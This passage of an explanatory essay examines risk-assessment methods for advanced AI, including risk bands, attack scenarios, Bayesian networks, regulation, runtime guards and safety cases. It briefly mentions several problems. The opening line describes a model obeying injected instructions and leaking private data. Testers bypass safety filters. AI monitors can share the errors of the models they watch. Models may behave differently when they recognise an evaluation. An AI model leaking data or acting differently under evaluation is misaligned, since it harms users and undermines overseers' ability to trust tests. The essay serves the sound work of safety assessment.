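4. It follows the instructions and sends private data to the attacker.

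Working forward from the document store resembles building an event tree. Assessors can also start from the leaked data and work back to what made the leak possible, as in a fault tree.

They estimate the likelihood of each step, given the steps before it. A simplified misuse scenario has three:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

If these probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.025 over the assessment period, their product is 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. If each could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could range from about 1 in 54,000 to 1 in 74. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask for broad bands, with nine likelihood levels, from odds of between 1:1 and 1:10 down to less than one in a trillion, and six severity levels that end in global catastrophe. Assessors record the evidence for each estimate. For example, if testers bypassed a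 safety filter in 30% of attempts, that would be partial evidence for the probability of one step.

A risk matrix turns each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9, and a report card shows the highest level in each group of aspects. An ordinary PRA would add up the scenarios instead. If ten independent scenarios of equal severity each had a probability of 1 in 2,000, the chance of at least one would be about 1 in 200, but the report card would show the level for a single scenario. A separate table counts the scenarios in each cell of the matrix, so a careful reader could notice the difference.

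There is still little evidence that the method works. Specialists in high-risk industries reviewed it and liked the two-way tracing and the written assumptions, but asked for exercises to calibrate assessors. According to the project's website, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, the first alpha version of the workbook dates from November 2024. In their paper, Wisakanto and colleagues describe the workbook as undergoing "initial user testing" and report no results. Nobody yet knows whether two teams would choose the same bands. A good trial would test this by having several teams assess the same model separately, as the ASSURANCE project did for an ammonia store.

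### Scenarios or Bayesian networks?

In 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the findings of a workshop they held with 22 experts. They concentrated on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some ways of losing control of AI. They also compared two methods for calculating such risks. Several of them had helped to devise one or the other, so the comparison is well informed but not independent.

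In scenario-based estimation, analysts choose one kind of attack and estimate its yearly damage with and without AI. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $2 million a year. If AI raised the number of attempts to 150 and the success rate to 3%, the expected damage would be $4.5 million, which is $2.5 million more than without AI. Analysts estimate the baseline from past attacks and ask experts to judge what a model's benchmark scores imply for each step.

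A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which each variable has a probability that depends on its causes. Analysts can include defences as well as attackers, and calculate the chance that the risk crosses a limit at which a regulator would act. The network can also represent dependence between variables, which multiplying their probabilities would miss. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being able to write malicious software and a 10% chance of being able to hide it. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1%, but if one underlying skill determines both, it is 10%.

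This detail requires many estimates. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 conditional probabilities, and experts may have little basis for most of them. A standard network also cannot contain a feedback loop, such as defenders improving their systems after an attack and attackers then changing their methods.

Scenarios seem better for finding which step of an attack to block, and networks seem better for questions in which many causes interact. The workshop participants expected the field to need several models. If the models disagree about total damage but rank the safeguards in the same order, the ranking may still be useful.

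Other problems affect both methods:

- Benchmarks show whether a model has an ability, but not how often people will use it to cause harm. Incident records often omit whether the attacker used AI.
- Analysts can cover only some scenarios, so their totals may be lower bounds. A regulator setting a safety limit needs an upper bound.
- The catastrophes have not happened, so nobody can check the predicted frequencies. Researchers can check some steps, for example by measuring how much a model helps novices complete a hacking challenge.
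- Few experts understand both AI and the relevant threat. Language models could supply estimates instead, but they might share the faults of the models under assessment.
- Developers have the best information and a commercial reason to report low risks. Some participants wanted developers to build the first risk model and independent evaluators to challenge it.

The novice experiments are the most promising of these because they replace a guess with a measurement. But their results cover only one step, and a better model may soon make them out of date.

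### What developers must model

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls on its signatories to estimate and model systemic risks, according to Jackson and colleagues. Measure 3.3, on risk modelling, applies to providers of the most advanced models. The code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which methods qualify. Developers could therefore choose broad risk bands, attack scenarios or a Bayesian network, and regulators would have trouble comparing the results.

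California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is more specific about harm. Jackson and colleagues report that it requires developers to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but the law also leaves most of the method unspecified.

Developers' safety policies often set limits in words, such as "meaningful uplift" in making a biological weapon. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Numerical limits would be easier to enforce only if assessors could estimate the risk consistently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes conflicts with established risk management from failures to carry out agreed practices. A better PRA would help with the conflicts but would not make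 developers carry out those practices.

### Can engineers manage without a complete list?

One reply to the objection is to restrict what the model does. Suppose the example plant's owners use a language model only to read delivery papers and tell operators whether a tanker contains A. The model then has a design intent, and the team can apply OTHER THAN to find a serious deviation, in which the model reports A when the tanker contains something else. The trip cannot detect the wrong material, so the team would keep the chemical analysis of each delivery. This works well for the plant's owners, but the model's developer cannot restrict millions of other users so tightly. Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that assessors may choose a convenient context that is narrower than the one in which people will use the system.

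An analysis that looks beyond the model can find hazards that come from the people and organisations around it. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work in which Jatho and colleagues applied STPA, the method based on unsafe control actions, to a system that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice. The team found previously unrecognised hazards in both. This addresses the complaint that analysts look only at the model. However, STPA does not give a frequency for each hazard, and both systems had a known purpose.

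Runtime checks go further because they can work without a list of the model's failures. If a learned controller set the speeds of both pumps in the example plant, the trip could still stop pump B whenever too little A arrived, regardless of why the controller erred. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several layers of such guards. The controller's error rate would still matter, because the improved trip fails on about 0.00013 of demands. If the controller caused three dangerous states a year, the plant would explode about 0.00039 times a year, nearly four times its target.

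A guard also needs a precise definition of danger. The trip compares two flows, but no similar measurement separates a harmful conversation from a harmless one. Developers can use another AI model as the guard, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it monitors. For general-purpose AI, Bloomfield and Rushby therefore rely more on resilience, which means accepting some failures, then recovering and learning from them. They admit that resilience does not directly apply where the harm would be irreversible, though the same techniques could help people detect near misses.

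A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Dong and colleagues start with the claim that their robot is acceptably safe. They replace this with the claim that it meets its safety requirements, which they then divide into claims about the robot's parts. The detector's error estimate supports one of these claims. A reviewer can then ask whether the requirements are complete and whether each piece of evidence is good enough.

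A developer might argue that a general-purpose model cannot do some dangerous task. This argument can justify a very low probability for every pathway that requires the task, but it no longer holds once a new model can do it. The developer then has to argue that the model will not do the task, or that safeguards would stop it. Tests are weaker evidence for this because a model may behave differently when it recognises an evaluation, a concern raised by participants at the workshop.

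Wisakanto and colleagues add that one false claim can undermine a whole safety case. If an argument needed ten independent claims and each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be only about 60%. Jackson and colleagues see safety cases as a complement to risk models, because a safety case need not cover every risk or estimate how likely each one is. A developer could use a PRA to support particular claims, but the reviewer would still have to ask which hazards the developer had left out.
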